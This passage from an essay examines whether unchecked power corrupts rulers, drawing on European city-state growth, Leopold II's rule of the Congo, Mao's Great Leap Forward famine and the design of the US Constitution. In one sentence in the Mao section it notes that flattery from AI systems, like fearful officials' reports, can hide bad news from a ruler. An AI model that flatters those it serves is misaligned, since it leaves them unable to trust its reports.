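| Northern Italy | 123 | −134 |
| Belgium | 28 | −222 |
| Austria | −20 | −110 |
| Spain | −72 | −103 |
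| France | 124 | 226 |

England influences the result more than any other region, and leaving it out reduces the estimated effect by almost 30 per cent. Its figure of 695 comes from a single period, 1650 to 1800, when London grew enormously. De Long and Shleifer admit that their analysis does not explain why England industrialised first. France is the exception, since its cities grew faster under the Bourbons.

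Prosperous cities may also have been better at resisting princes, in which case growth would have produced free government rather than the reverse. De Long and Shleifer respond with cases where conquest came first. Southern Italy was richer than the north in 1050, when Norman princes were taking it over, but by 1500 the self-governing north was far ahead. In the Low Countries, the Habsburgs kept control of the south but lost the north to a revolt, and many people in Antwerp fled to Amsterdam to escape Spanish taxes and the Inquisition. These cases matter a good deal because the data cover only nine regions, and they make it hard to believe that prosperity alone determined which regions were free.

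De Long and Shleifer think taxation was the main reason for slower growth. A prince wanted revenue for his court and his wars, while merchants and landowners who controlled taxes also had to pay them. This is close to corruption in the ordinary sense, because the prince used his power to take what he wanted at his subjects' expense. But Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012) notes that historians have found much higher taxes in city-states such as Florence than in feudal states. Perhaps the predictability of taxes mattered more than their level. A merchant can plan more easily for a high tax that a council of merchants has agreed to than for the chance that a prince will confiscate his warehouse.

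De Long and Shleifer argue that few hereditary princes could count on their descendants keeping the throne, which weakened their incentive to protect their subjects' wealth for those descendants to tax. They list 31 rulers of England between 1066 and 1702, and for 18 of them the succession went badly wrong. The chance that the crown would pass peacefully to a ruler's legitimate grandchild, or another heir of that generation, was 22 per cent. The danger usually came from the ruler's own relatives. Light taxes would not protect a king from an ambitious brother, but an army might, and he needed money straight away to pay for one.

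## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II ruled Belgium with a parliament and the Congo without one, so his case lets us compare the two conditions without comparing different monarchs. He was the constitutional king of the Belgians from 1865 until he died in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he was also the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory about 76 times the size of Belgium. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita calls this a "nearly-perfect natural experiment" in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). Leopold treated the two peoples very differently, which suggests that opportunity, rather than character, explains the difference. However, he had tried several times to acquire a colony before he got one, and a less ambitious king might have used the same freedom differently.

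### What the king controlled

Leopold had real political power in Belgium. Bueno de Mesquita describes how Leopold's father had stretched the constitution by dismissing ministers, dissolving parliament and delaying his signature on bills he disliked. Leopold twice removed cabinets over their policies. But he could not tax or legislate without parliament, and he openly regretted it.

| | Belgium | Congo Free State |
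|---|---|---|
| Money | Parliament voted taxes and spending | Leopold taxed by decree and kept the accounts of his own domain secret |
| Force | Leopold commanded the army, but parliament paid for it | His officials commanded the Force Publique, an army of about 18,000 men |
| Law | He could obstruct bills, but only parliament could pass them | He made laws by decree, and prosecutors needed his governor-general's consent to charge a European |
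| Information | Newspapers and members of parliament could criticise the government | Travellers to the interior depended on state steamers, or on state permission to use others |

Even in the Congo he depended on other people. He never went there, so he relied on reports from officials and companies. The other European powers had accepted his claim partly because he promised free trade and an end to slavery.

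### From land decrees to hostages

A decree of July 1885 gave Leopold's Congo state all "vacant" land, and officials came to treat everything outside the villages and cultivated fields as vacant, including the forests where people hunted and gathered. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold extended the claim to raw materials such as rubber. The state could then prosecute villagers for theft if they sold wild rubber, and prosecute the traders who bought it for receiving stolen goods.

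The pneumatic tyre was then creating a huge demand for rubber. According to *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021), the state had too few people to collect it, so Leopold gave companies exclusive rights over whole river basins. The largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, received theirs in 1892. In return, the state usually took about half of a company's shares. Leopold also kept a crown domain for himself. Félicien Cattier, a Brussels professor, estimated that it brought in at least 70 million francs over ten years.

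Most Congolese had no European money, so the state taxed them in labour and let the companies collect the tax for their own profit. Agents counted the men in each village and typically demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. A law of 1903 limited the tax to forty hours' work a month. But Lowes and Montero report that men around Baringa, in Abir's territory, spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest. Even at eight hours a day, that is about 170 hours a month.

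The companies posted armed guards, called sentries, in the villages, and preferred outsiders, who would be more willing to use violence. When a village delivered too little rubber, agents and sentries flogged men, locked up the chief or held women hostage until the rest arrived. In July 1902 one company held 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post. If people resisted, the sentries could call in the Force Publique. Its soldiers had to bring back a severed hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it.

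European agents earned bonuses on the rubber they collected, and the officials who set the quotas often did too. An agent who treated people decently and collected less rubber earned less.

### A British consul and the king's own commission

In 1903 the British consul Roger Casement travelled up the Congo River, which he had known in 1887. Casement (1904), in *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, praised the state for suppressing the open slave trade, but found half-deserted towns and people exhausted by the state's demands. In the village of Montaka, each household supplied resin worth about £2 8s a year and received about 1s 4d, a thirty-sixth of its value.

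In another village, which had failed to deliver enough chickens, some thirty soldiers had taken away 25 men and imposed a fine of 2,750 francs. The only legal penalty Casement could find was a week in prison and a fine of up to 200 francs, which only a court could impose. Villagers told him that they had sold their wives and children to pay. He could not check everything they said, but he traced two of the children and confirmed that their parents had sold them.

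The Congo government dismissed such accusations as a campaign by people who envied its success. It pointed out that exports had risen from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902, that every colony had crime, and that British colonies taxed Africans too. But in July 1904 Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry. One of its three members was the president of his own appeal court in the Congo, so critics had little reason to expect much from it.

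The commission spent more than four months in the Congo and heard hundreds of witnesses. George Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry* (1906) summarised its report in English for the Baptist Missionary Society and added his critical notes. The commissioners praised the railway and the magistrates and defended forced labour in principle, but they confirmed much of what Casement and the missionaries had reported, including hostage-taking, floggings and killings by sentries. Abir's director called the sentries a necessary evil. A company document showed that villagers had killed or wounded 142 sentries in the first seven months of 1905, which suggests how much violence there was on both sides.

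The commission was more lenient about mutilation. It accepted that soldiers had cut off hands, sometimes from living people they believed dead, but called this an old local custom and found no case in which a white man had ordered it done to living people. The missionaries replied that they had never heard of such a custom, and that sentries had started cutting off hands to prove their kills to their white superiors. The government did not publish the witnesses' statements, so readers at the time could not check the commission's conclusions against them.

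### How many people the Congo lost

Estimates of the fall in population range from about 1.2 million to 10 million. Lowes and Montero cite the highest figure, about half the population, but for 1880 to 1920, a period that began before Leopold's rule and ended after it. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million "may have been killed". That overstates the killings, because a fall in population also includes deaths from disease and hunger, people who fled abroad and children never born.

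Nobody counted the population when Leopold took over, so historians have to work backwards. If *N* people remained afterwards and a share *s* of the original population had gone, the loss was

*N* · *s* / (1 − *s*)

With roughly 10 million people left, a fall of one half means a loss of 10 million people, a fall of a quarter 3.3 million and a fall of a tenth 1.1 million. The estimated loss therefore depends almost entirely on *s*, the share of the population lost, and the evidence for *s* comes mainly from places that Europeans happened to visit.

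Many of those places had lost most of their people. Casement thought Lukolela had fallen from 5,000 inhabitants in 1887 to fewer than 600, and Bolobo from 40,000 to 7,000 or 8,000. But these towns stood on the river, where the state's demands were heavy and people could escape to French territory on the other bank. Further inland, in the river basins where Abir operated, the commission saw large villages with many children.

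The causes of the decline are uncertain too. The commission mainly blamed smallpox and sleeping sickness, while the missionaries said that in many places the decline had begun before sleeping sickness arrived. Disease is hard to separate from other causes, because people who had to neglect their fields or hide in the forest were hungrier and died more easily when they fell ill.

### Whose support a ruler needs

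Bueno de Mesquita explains Leopold's records in Belgium and the Congo with selectorate theory, which he developed with colleagues. The theory assumes that rulers want first to stay in power and second to control as much money as possible. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita writes that what matters is "how many people a leader has to keep happy". AI might reduce that number by replacing soldiers and officials.

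Suppose a ruler has a million francs to spend. He can divide it among his essential supporters or build sewers worth 50 francs to every inhabitant. If he needs 1,000 supporters, each would get 1,000 francs in cash, so they prefer cash. If he needs 100,000, each would get only 10 francs, so they prefer sewers. In general, with *R* francs, *W* essential supporters and a public benefit worth *b* to each person, supporters prefer cash when

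*R* / *W* > *b*

A small coalition is also more loyal if the ruler could easily replace its members. If he needs 1,000 supporters and 100,000 people are eligible, a supporter who defects to a rival has perhaps a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place in the rival's coalition. Because defecting is so risky, supporters will accept smaller rewards, and the ruler can keep the rest.

In the Congo, Leopold needed officials, company agents and soldiers, and he let them profit from the rubber. The villagers could not remove him, so he gained nothing politically by spending money on them. In Belgium, meanwhile, he backed a large public works programme in 1886 and an 1889 law that banned employers from hiring children under twelve.

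The Belgian half of the argument is weaker. Leopold had inherited his throne and no election could remove him, so it is unclear why he needed broad support to survive. He could do little without parliament, so the law of 1889 is evidence about parliament at least as much as about him. Bueno de Mesquita also credits Leopold with compulsory primary education, which Belgium introduced only in 1914, after Leopold's death. He says Leopold promoted votes for all men, but his own theory predicts that rulers will keep the number of essential supporters as small as they can. He cites a statistical analysis of energy use to show that economic growth sped up under Leopold, but in the equation he prints, energy use grew only about half as fast during the reign as in other years.

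The contrast holds despite these problems. Belgium's institutions stopped Leopold from taking hostages there without having to make him a better man.

### Racism, distance and rubber

Leopold's Belgian subjects were white and his Congolese subjects were black, so his record alone cannot separate the effects of racism from those of unrestrained power. Racism was part of the system, and even the commission that exposed the abuses thought Africans were naturally idle and understood only force. To address this problem, Bueno de Mesquita points to Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but like Leopold he relied on a small group of supporters, stole on a vast scale and had many of his subjects killed. His case shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without racism, but not that racism made no difference under Leopold. Racism may help to explain why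 so many Europeans tolerated for so long what they would not have accepted at home.

Leopold could use his distance from the Congo as an excuse, since his government had officially banned some of the worst practices, including taking women hostage. But the government kept the incentives that produced them. In February 1904, the month Britain published Casement's report, the governor-general told his officials that the new labour law had to keep increasing revenue, not just maintain it.

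Other colonies were also far from Europe and run by people with similar views about race. Lord Cromer, who in effect governed Egypt for Britain, sailed along part of the Congo state's border on the upper Nile in January 1903. In a letter printed with Casement's report, he reported many villages on the British-ruled bank but none on Leopold's, where people had fled from the soldiers. Cromer was not neutral and saw little beyond the riverbank, but the contrast suggests that distance and racism were not enough to produce what happened in the Congo.

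The rubber boom explains the timing better. Before it, the Congo had survived on Leopold's own money and loans from Belgium, and afterwards the Congo made him rich. Conditions were also generally worst where there was rubber to collect. Around Lake Mantumba, people who had fled began to return once the state gave up its rubber tax. But demand for rubber alone does not lead to hostage-taking. Near Stanley Falls, where four companies competed for rubber, the commission heard no complaints.

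The French Congo is the hardest case for Bueno de Mesquita's explanation. France was a republic in which all men could vote, so its government needed a very large coalition. Yet in 1899 it divided most of the territory among about forty companies, whose agents also used forced labour and took hostages. The explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza led an official inquiry there in 1905, but the government suppressed its report. Lowes and Montero note that such concessions led to violence in the African colonies of several European powers.

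Bueno de Mesquita replies that governments at home restrained other colonisers at least modestly and that abuses elsewhere were less severe, though he gives no figures. A better defence is that the French government needed the votes of people in France but not of Africans in the Congo. If so, a large coalition protects mainly the people who belong to it. Belgium's later rule of the Congo fits this. Bueno de Mesquita considers it a significant improvement on Leopold's, but Lowes and Montero describe forced labour and compulsory cash crops under Belgian rule too.

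People may not even need to belong to the coalition to gain protection. In the early years of Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, yet workers gained some protection before most of them had the vote. They could strike, riot and read newspapers that supported them. Congolese villagers also fought back, but their own labour helped to pay for the army they were fighting.

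### How the personal regime ended

The journalist Edmund Morel concluded from trade figures that people in Leopold's Congo were being forced to work. The Congo was exporting large quantities of rubber and ivory but importing little except weapons, and people selling their rubber freely would have wanted something in return. Morel published the missionaries' testimony and photographs and helped found the Congo Reform Association, which put pressure on the British government.

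Belgian politicians would not act on a foreign report, according to an account quoted in the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, so they debated the findings of Leopold's commission instead. The commission's report (Janssens, Nisco and colleagues, 1905) had appeared in the Congo state's official bulletin, and Leopold could hardly dismiss it as British propaganda. In response, his officials had him appoint another commission to study the recommendations.

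By then the business was also failing. The companies had nearly exhausted the wild rubber in the upper Congo basin by 1905, and Abir and Anversoise withdrew in 1906. Missionaries had seen baskets of severed hands as early as 1895, but exposure came when Leopold had less left to defend. It is hard to say whether exposure would have succeeded ten years earlier.

Leopold had been able to ignore the Congolese for 23 years, but pressure from foreign governments and the Belgian parliament forced him to hand the Congo over to Belgium in November 1908. Before the transfer, he had the Congo state's archives burned.

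## Mao Zedong and the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. Unlike Leopold, who wanted money from the Congo and got it, Mao seems to have had little personal profit in view. Greed therefore explains little of the famine, and the case bears more on Benjamin Constant's suspicion that power spoils judgment.

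### From steel targets to famine

Mao thought the government under his premier, Zhou Enlai, was pursuing growth too slowly. *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?* (Torigian, 2026) recounts that around the start of the campaign Mao gave control of the economy to the party's Secretariat, whose leaders he expected to be keener. In June 1958 he called for 10.7 million tons of steel, up from the six million he had spoken of earlier. About 90 million people joined the steel drive, which took labour away from the fields. Officials also merged farms into people's communes, where peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not keep grain of their own.

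Each autumn the state collected grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for foreign machinery. Planners set quotas according to the harvests they expected. Local officials who wanted promotion, or feared missing their targets, exaggerated their harvests, which raised these expectations. The figures in the table cover 19 provinces and come from Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. The last column is the product of the other two.

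| Year | Grain harvest (million tons) | Share the state took | Grain the state took (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 20 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 27 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 30 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 20 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 16 |

In 1959 the harvest fell by 13 per cent, yet the state took more grain than it had the year before. The communal kitchens ran out of food early in 1960, the government did not let peasants leave to look for it elsewhere, and deaths peaked that spring.

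Meng and colleagues cite three estimates of the death toll. The demographers Ansley Coale and Judith Banister used censuses and other population statistics; Coale estimated 16.5 million deaths and Banister 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million from party archives. Such figures count excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal years, so they depend on how many deaths went unrecorded and on what death rate counts as normal. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand a year lowers the three-year total by about 2 million. The cause of death is less uncertain than in the Congo, because infectious disease played only a small part.

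### Peng Dehuai's letter

In the spring of 1959, the party's leaders made officials return property taken from peasants. In July, before that year's harvest, the leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Time's *No Dissent* includes a first-person account whose writer expected the Central Committee to keep correcting radical policies.

On 14 July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai (1959), set out the campaign's failings in a private letter to Mao. He criticised exaggerated claims and what he called "petit-bourgeois fanaticism", and excused his bluntness by comparing himself to a rough warrior in a Chinese novel. Mao circulated the letter among the other leaders.

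Mao replied on 23 July, in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959). He took the main responsibility for the steel target, admitted that he had not thought about how to transport the coal and iron, and told his listeners to argue back if they disagreed. But he also made light of the shortages of vegetables, soap and hair-grips, and warned wavering comrades that they were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists". He said that if the newspapers printed only failures, the government would fall, and he would lead the peasants against it himself. If the army refused to follow him, he would raise another, though he thought the army would follow.

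Listeners could take this as permission to speak or as a warning not to, and staying silent was safer. Mao could accept that the high targets were wrong, as long as nobody used them against him. In a later speech at Lushan, printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he called the targets an idol that the party now had to break, but he also treated requests for freedom to speak as an attack on the party's general line.

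Peng lost his post. By September he had written a letter, also printed in the *Selected Works*, thanking Mao and the party for their patience in correcting him. Two days after circulating the letter, Mao said in his *Speech At The Enlarged Session Of The Military Affairs Committee* (1959) that some comrades had never been Marxists.

The state would not collect the year's grain until October and November, so there was still time to lower the quotas. Meng and colleagues think this could have reduced deaths if other leaders had believed Peng. Instead, the state took its largest share of the harvest that autumn and did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. Mao might have kept the quotas high even if Peng had said nothing. But after Lushan, any official who reported a shortage knew that Peng had lost his post as defence minister.

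In January 1962 the state president, Liu Shaoqi, told a conference of 7,000 officials that quite a few points in Peng's letter were correct, but he still defended the purge, saying that Peng had led a secret clique with foreign connections. Liu said that others who had made the same criticisms had a right to do so because they had no clique. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, translate this passage from a Red Guard pamphlet because the official edition of Liu's works leaves it out. They find too little evidence for the foreign plot and note that most scholars reject the claim that Peng led the clique.

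### Why the best farmland suffered most

Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had taken its grain in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. People needed an average of 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development, and far less to stay alive. Since people starved anyway, the food must have been very unevenly distributed. Death rates also rose most in the provinces that grew the most grain per person, whereas in ordinary years death rates were unrelated to grain production.

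Meng and colleagues attribute this to planners' inability to adjust the quotas to the harvest. Verifying production often took more than a year, so planners based quotas on old figures, and they took a larger share from productive areas. Meng and colleagues illustrate the problem with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of grain. One year in five, bad conditions cut both harvests by a fifth. The planners want everyone to have the same amount on average, and they fix the quotas in advance.

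| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Average expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has 336 tons for people who need 300, but region A, which has the best land, goes hungry. If *E* is the expected harvest, *H* the actual one and *c* the amount the planners mean to leave, the quota is *E* − *c*, and the region keeps

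*H* − (*E* − *c*) = *c* − (*E* − *H*)

When the harvest falls short, farmers lose the full amount from their own food. Productive regions lose more because their harvests can drop by a larger amount.

Official harvest figures from these years are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, land and population. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year. They took fewer survivors born in the famine years as a sign of a worse famine. They estimate that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, though they call the calculation rough.

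They also tested whether politically zealous provinces suffered more. Measures such as the size of earlier purges and the use of communal kitchens explained much less than farm productivity did. These results are only weak evidence for clearing Mao of blame, because the study compares provinces and he ruled all of them. If his authority raised quotas or delayed relief everywhere, the comparison would largely miss it.

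### What a feared ruler can know

Officials' ambition may have made the quotas worse. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. They reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain, and that political rank explained almost 17 per cent of the excess death rate. But the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials ranked close to the line between full and alternate membership and again found a difference in how much grain they took. The idea that ambition mattered remains plausible, but the 17 per cent should not be added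 to the share that Meng and colleagues attribute to quotas.

Fear can do similar damage. Suppose half of all counties have a bad harvest, and a share *s* of the officials in those counties report a good one. Officials with good harvests tell the truth. The chance that a good report hides a bad harvest is then

*s* / (1 + *s*)

If half of all news is bad and one official in ten reports bad news as good, a good report has a 9 per cent chance of being false. If eight in ten do so, the chance is 44 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 50 per cent and the ruler learns nothing from the reports. The more officials fear punishment for bad news, the less the ruler can learn from their good news. Flattery from courtiers or AI systems can have the same effect without any fear.

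A ruler who could check the reports might frighten officials into honesty instead, but Mao had weakened the means of checking. According to Meng and colleagues, the purges of 1957 had removed many able officials, including statisticians, and Mao had cut meetings of the Standing Committee, the party's highest body, from twice a week to six a year. Village leaders also had a long history of hiding grain for themselves or their neighbours, so an honest report of a poor harvest looked like an attempt to steal grain. The fixed quotas may even have been a response to this distrust. Setting quotas without using local reports removes the reason to falsify them, but it also means that true reports of hunger can't lower the quota.

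### When colleagues can no longer stop a ruler

In principle, the other leaders could have overruled Mao. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) suggests why they might not have. In its model, a dictator shares power with allies who can protect their share only by threatening a coup. The dictator takes a little more power at their expense. Because the allies cannot see everything he does and a failed coup would ruin them, they don't act when they only suspect him. Each time they let him go unchallenged, a later coup becomes harder. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the threat of a coup is credible and "established" once the dictator is too strong for the threat to work.

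A small example shows how suddenly restraint can disappear. Suppose a successful coup is worth 1 to an ally, and a failed one costs him 3. If *p* is the chance of success, he joins only when

*p* > 3 · (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 75 per cent. A ruler who lowers it from 80 to 70 per cent has become only slightly stronger, but his allies no longer have a threat to make. Committees do not solve this problem by themselves. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions restrain a dictator only while his allies could credibly rebel.

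By 1959 Mao's rule looked established. His defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a letter, and Mao could talk of raising a second army without anyone testing the threat. But calculation was not the only reason his colleagues obeyed him. Peng Zhen, who ran much of the Secretariat's work and was no relation to Peng Dehuai, believed Mao was a genius and often wanted to go faster than he did. When the starvation became impossible to ignore, Torigian writes, Peng Zhen sent Mao historical material on famines under the emperors to make him feel better.

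### Whether planning was to blame

Some economists would put less weight on Mao. Marginal Revolution's *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) describes an early version of the quota research as an applied study of the ideas of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge they need. More than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without free markets. These include deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, in which productive regions also seem to have suffered most. On this view, a committee of modest, well-meaning planners could have made the same mistake.

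Central planning could probably have caused a shortage. But China kept much the same quota system after the famine and took less grain, about 10 per cent of the harvest by 1965. Harvests per person fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times without another famine, though none fell as far as in 1959. Planning made the countryside vulnerable, but the size of the quotas was a political choice. Mao saw the danger despite his ideology. In 1957 he had warned party members against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants.

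The case for personal power is most convincing as an explanation of why the Leap was not stopped in time. Planning and communist belief help explain why the leaders started it, while the treatment of Peng Dehuai helps explain why they took so long to end it. Even this is hard to prove by comparing countries, because the Soviet Union also had both a feared ruler and a planned economy. The Leap is also weak evidence that power changed Mao, who had used purges to secure his position since the early 1940s. It only partly fits the opportunity explanation, because Mao was not using his power to carry out a hidden wish to starve peasants. His power did mean that nobody could make him admit a mistake while there was still time to correct it.

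### A retreat that Mao controlled

From the summer of 1960 the government sent workers back to their villages, allowed families to cook at home and grow some food for themselves, and sometimes ignored black markets. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew 30 million tons from its reserves, and began importing more grain than it exported.

At the conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962, Peng Zhen said that Mao too had made mistakes and that the party was afraid to criticise him. Torigian, reviewing a biography of Peng Zhen by Yen-Lin Chung, argues that Peng was doing what he thought Mao wanted. Mao had called the conference himself. Shortly before it, he had complained that a draft report treated him like a saint, and had told the Secretariat not to be afraid to discuss his faults. Torigian rejects the view, long held by historians, that Mao's colleagues turned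 on him and that he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to regain the control he had lost.

Liu Shaoqi, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun quickly began to reverse the Leap's policies, until Mao decided in 1962 that they had gone too far. Over the next few years he withdrew from daily business and kept changing his mind, and officials struggled to guess his wishes. Peng Zhen guessed better than most and grew overconfident. In 1965 he resisted an attack on one of his deputies in Beijing, not realising that Mao supported it. The following year the leadership condemned him, and none of his colleagues defended him. Peng himself voted for the document that condemned him because, he later said, "I thought the Chairman was still right." He had earlier helped to defeat plans for a legal system that might have protected him.

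## The United States Constitution and the assumption that rulers cannot be trusted

Restraining Mao would have required colleagues willing to risk their careers, and he had very few. The men who drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 wanted restraints that would work even if most politicians were timid or selfish. They divided power, which limits the damage whether power changes people, attracts the wrong people or gives them opportunities to abuse it. Because the plan helps in all three cases, it is poor evidence about which explanation is right.

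### Treating every ruler as a knave

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of the framers' assumption in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He called it a "just political maxim" that anyone designing a government must suppose every man a knave. Otherwise people's liberty and property would depend on their rulers' goodwill, which he thought was no security at all. According to the National Constitution Center, the framer Alexander Hamilton took the phrase directly from this essay.

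Hume did not believe that most people are knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" but "false in fact". He explained it partly by party loyalty. Most people care about their honour, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore what opponents think. Majority voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways 51 members of an assembly of 100, the assembly acts as if the other 49 did not exist. Both reasons concern politicians' circumstances rather than their characters, so they are closest to the opportunity explanation.

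Hume's own example of a working restraint relied on what the king's opponents called corruption. The House of Commons alone could grant money, so it could have taken the king's powers one by one. Hume thought it held back because the king had many well-paid offices to hand out, and members who hoped for one had a reason to support him. Hume condemned private bribery, but he thought the constitution needed some influence of this sort to stay in balance.

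The French writer Montesquieu wrote that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it", and will go as far as he can, in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a part of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Acton made a similar claim in 1887. Montesquieu concluded that only power can check power. A ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can do both tyrannically, and if he also judges cases, nobody can appeal against him.

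Montesquieu thought separate offices were not enough if the same sort of people filled them all. Venice had one council to make laws, another to carry them out and a third to judge, but he considered them almost a single power because all their members came from the same nobility.

### How each device is meant to work

James Madison defended the new Constitution in newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published as *The Federalist*. In *Selections from the Federalist*, Madison called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people holding them were elected. But he doubted that a written rule would keep the powers separate. Virginia's constitution strictly separated them, yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that its legislature had often decided matters that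 belonged to the courts.

In 1783 and 1784, Pennsylvania's council of censors looked for breaches of the state constitution and found many, but as far as Madison knew, its decisions changed nothing. Some of its leading members had held office during the years under review, and the same two parties opposed each other on every question. Madison called written constitutional limits like Pennsylvania's "parchment barriers".

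Madison's remedy was to give officeholders both the means to resist one another and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For example, if a president starts spending money that Congress has not granted, even a senator who cares little about the Constitution has a selfish reason to stop him, because her votes on spending are a large part of her own power.

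The framers divided power so that no institution could do much alone. Congress passes laws, but the president can veto them, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Madison wanted to split the legislature into two chambers elected in different ways because he expected it to be the strongest branch. The states kept powers of their own, so they and the federal government could also restrain each other.

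Fixed terms remove bad rulers without anyone having to prove that they are bad. The Constitution gave members of the House of Representatives two years, presidents four and senators six. It originally set no limit on re-election, which Jefferson thought was one of its worst defects. Since 1951, the Twenty-Second Amendment has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Such a limit also removes the fear of losing the next election, as the Brazilian mayors showed.

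Impeachment is for officials too dangerous to leave in place until their term ends. The House accuses an official by a simple majority, and the Senate holds a trial and can remove the official by a two-thirds vote. Montesquieu had argued for separating the two tasks because the people's representatives speak for the injured party and so should not also be the judges, while an ordinary court might give in to such a powerful accuser. He thought a king's ministers should face trial but the king should not, whereas the Constitution lets Congress impeach the president at any time during his term.

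Judicial review allows courts to refuse to apply a law or an order that conflicts with the Constitution. The Constitution does not state this power outright, but Hamilton argued for it in *The Federalist*, and the Supreme Court claimed it in 1803. Federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, which in practice usually means for life, and Madison expected this to free them from dependence on whoever had appointed them. But they have no army or budget, so their rulings have an effect only if other officials obey.

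### Planning for the rare bad ruler

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended designing a government for the worst politicians, even if most are decent. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) summarises their argument that harm grows faster than misconduct, so the average harm is greater than the harm an average ruler would do.

Suppose the harm a ruler does equals the square of their misconduct score. If every ruler scores 5, the average harm is 25. If half score 0 and half score 10, the average score is still 5, but the average harm is 50.

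A second example, with invented figures, shows how few bad rulers it takes to justify checks. Each figure is how much better or worse off a country is after one ruler's time in office.

| | Good ruler | Bad ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Without checks | +10 | −200 |
| With checks | +6 | −20 |

Checks cost something under a good ruler, because they delay or block useful measures. If *p* is the chance that a ruler is bad, the average results are:

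Without checks: 10 · (1 − *p*) − 200 · *p* = 10 − 210 · *p*

With checks: 6 · (1 − *p*) − 20 · *p* = 6 − 26 · *p*

The country does better without checks only if 184 · *p* is less than 4, so *p* must be below about 2.2 per cent. Someone who trusts 95 politicians out of 100 should still want checks, because at that level of trust the average result is 4.7 with checks and −0.5 without them.

In general, the threshold is

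cost under a good ruler / (cost under a good ruler + harm prevented under a bad one)

which here is 4 / (4 + 180). If a bad ruler without checks did only 30 units of harm instead of 200, the threshold would be about 29 per cent. People who disagree about checks may therefore agree about how common bad rulers are, but not about how much damage the worst could do. Leopold's Congo and Mao's famine are reasons to put that figure high. The example also assumes that checks do not affect how many rulers are bad, and that they work when a bad ruler tests them. Critics have questioned the first assumption, and recent history casts doubt on the second.

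### Whether distrust makes people worse

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that strict rules can weaken the virtue they are meant to replace. He accepted that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians. The idea comes from psychology. People who do something for its own sake may lose interest if someone starts paying or ordering them to do it, particularly if they feel controlled. Frey and colleagues give the example of psychiatric patients who were paid to make their beds and then became less willing to do it unpaid.

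Their evidence on constitutions comes from Swiss tax records for 1965, 1970 and 1978. About a third of the 26 cantons gave citizens a large direct say through meetings, referendums and initiatives, while another third left most decisions to elected representatives. After allowing for income, tax rates and the risk of an audit, the share of income hidden from the tax office was 7.7 percentage points lower than average in the first group and 4 points higher in the second.

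This is weak evidence against checks on rulers. Cantons where people already trusted one another may have been readier to adopt referendums. Frey and colleagues also report 78 observations, but their figures imply only about 50. More importantly, the people who hid less income were taxpayers, who have no power over others. Referendums let voters overrule their politicians, so these cantons trusted citizens more but gave politicians less freedom.

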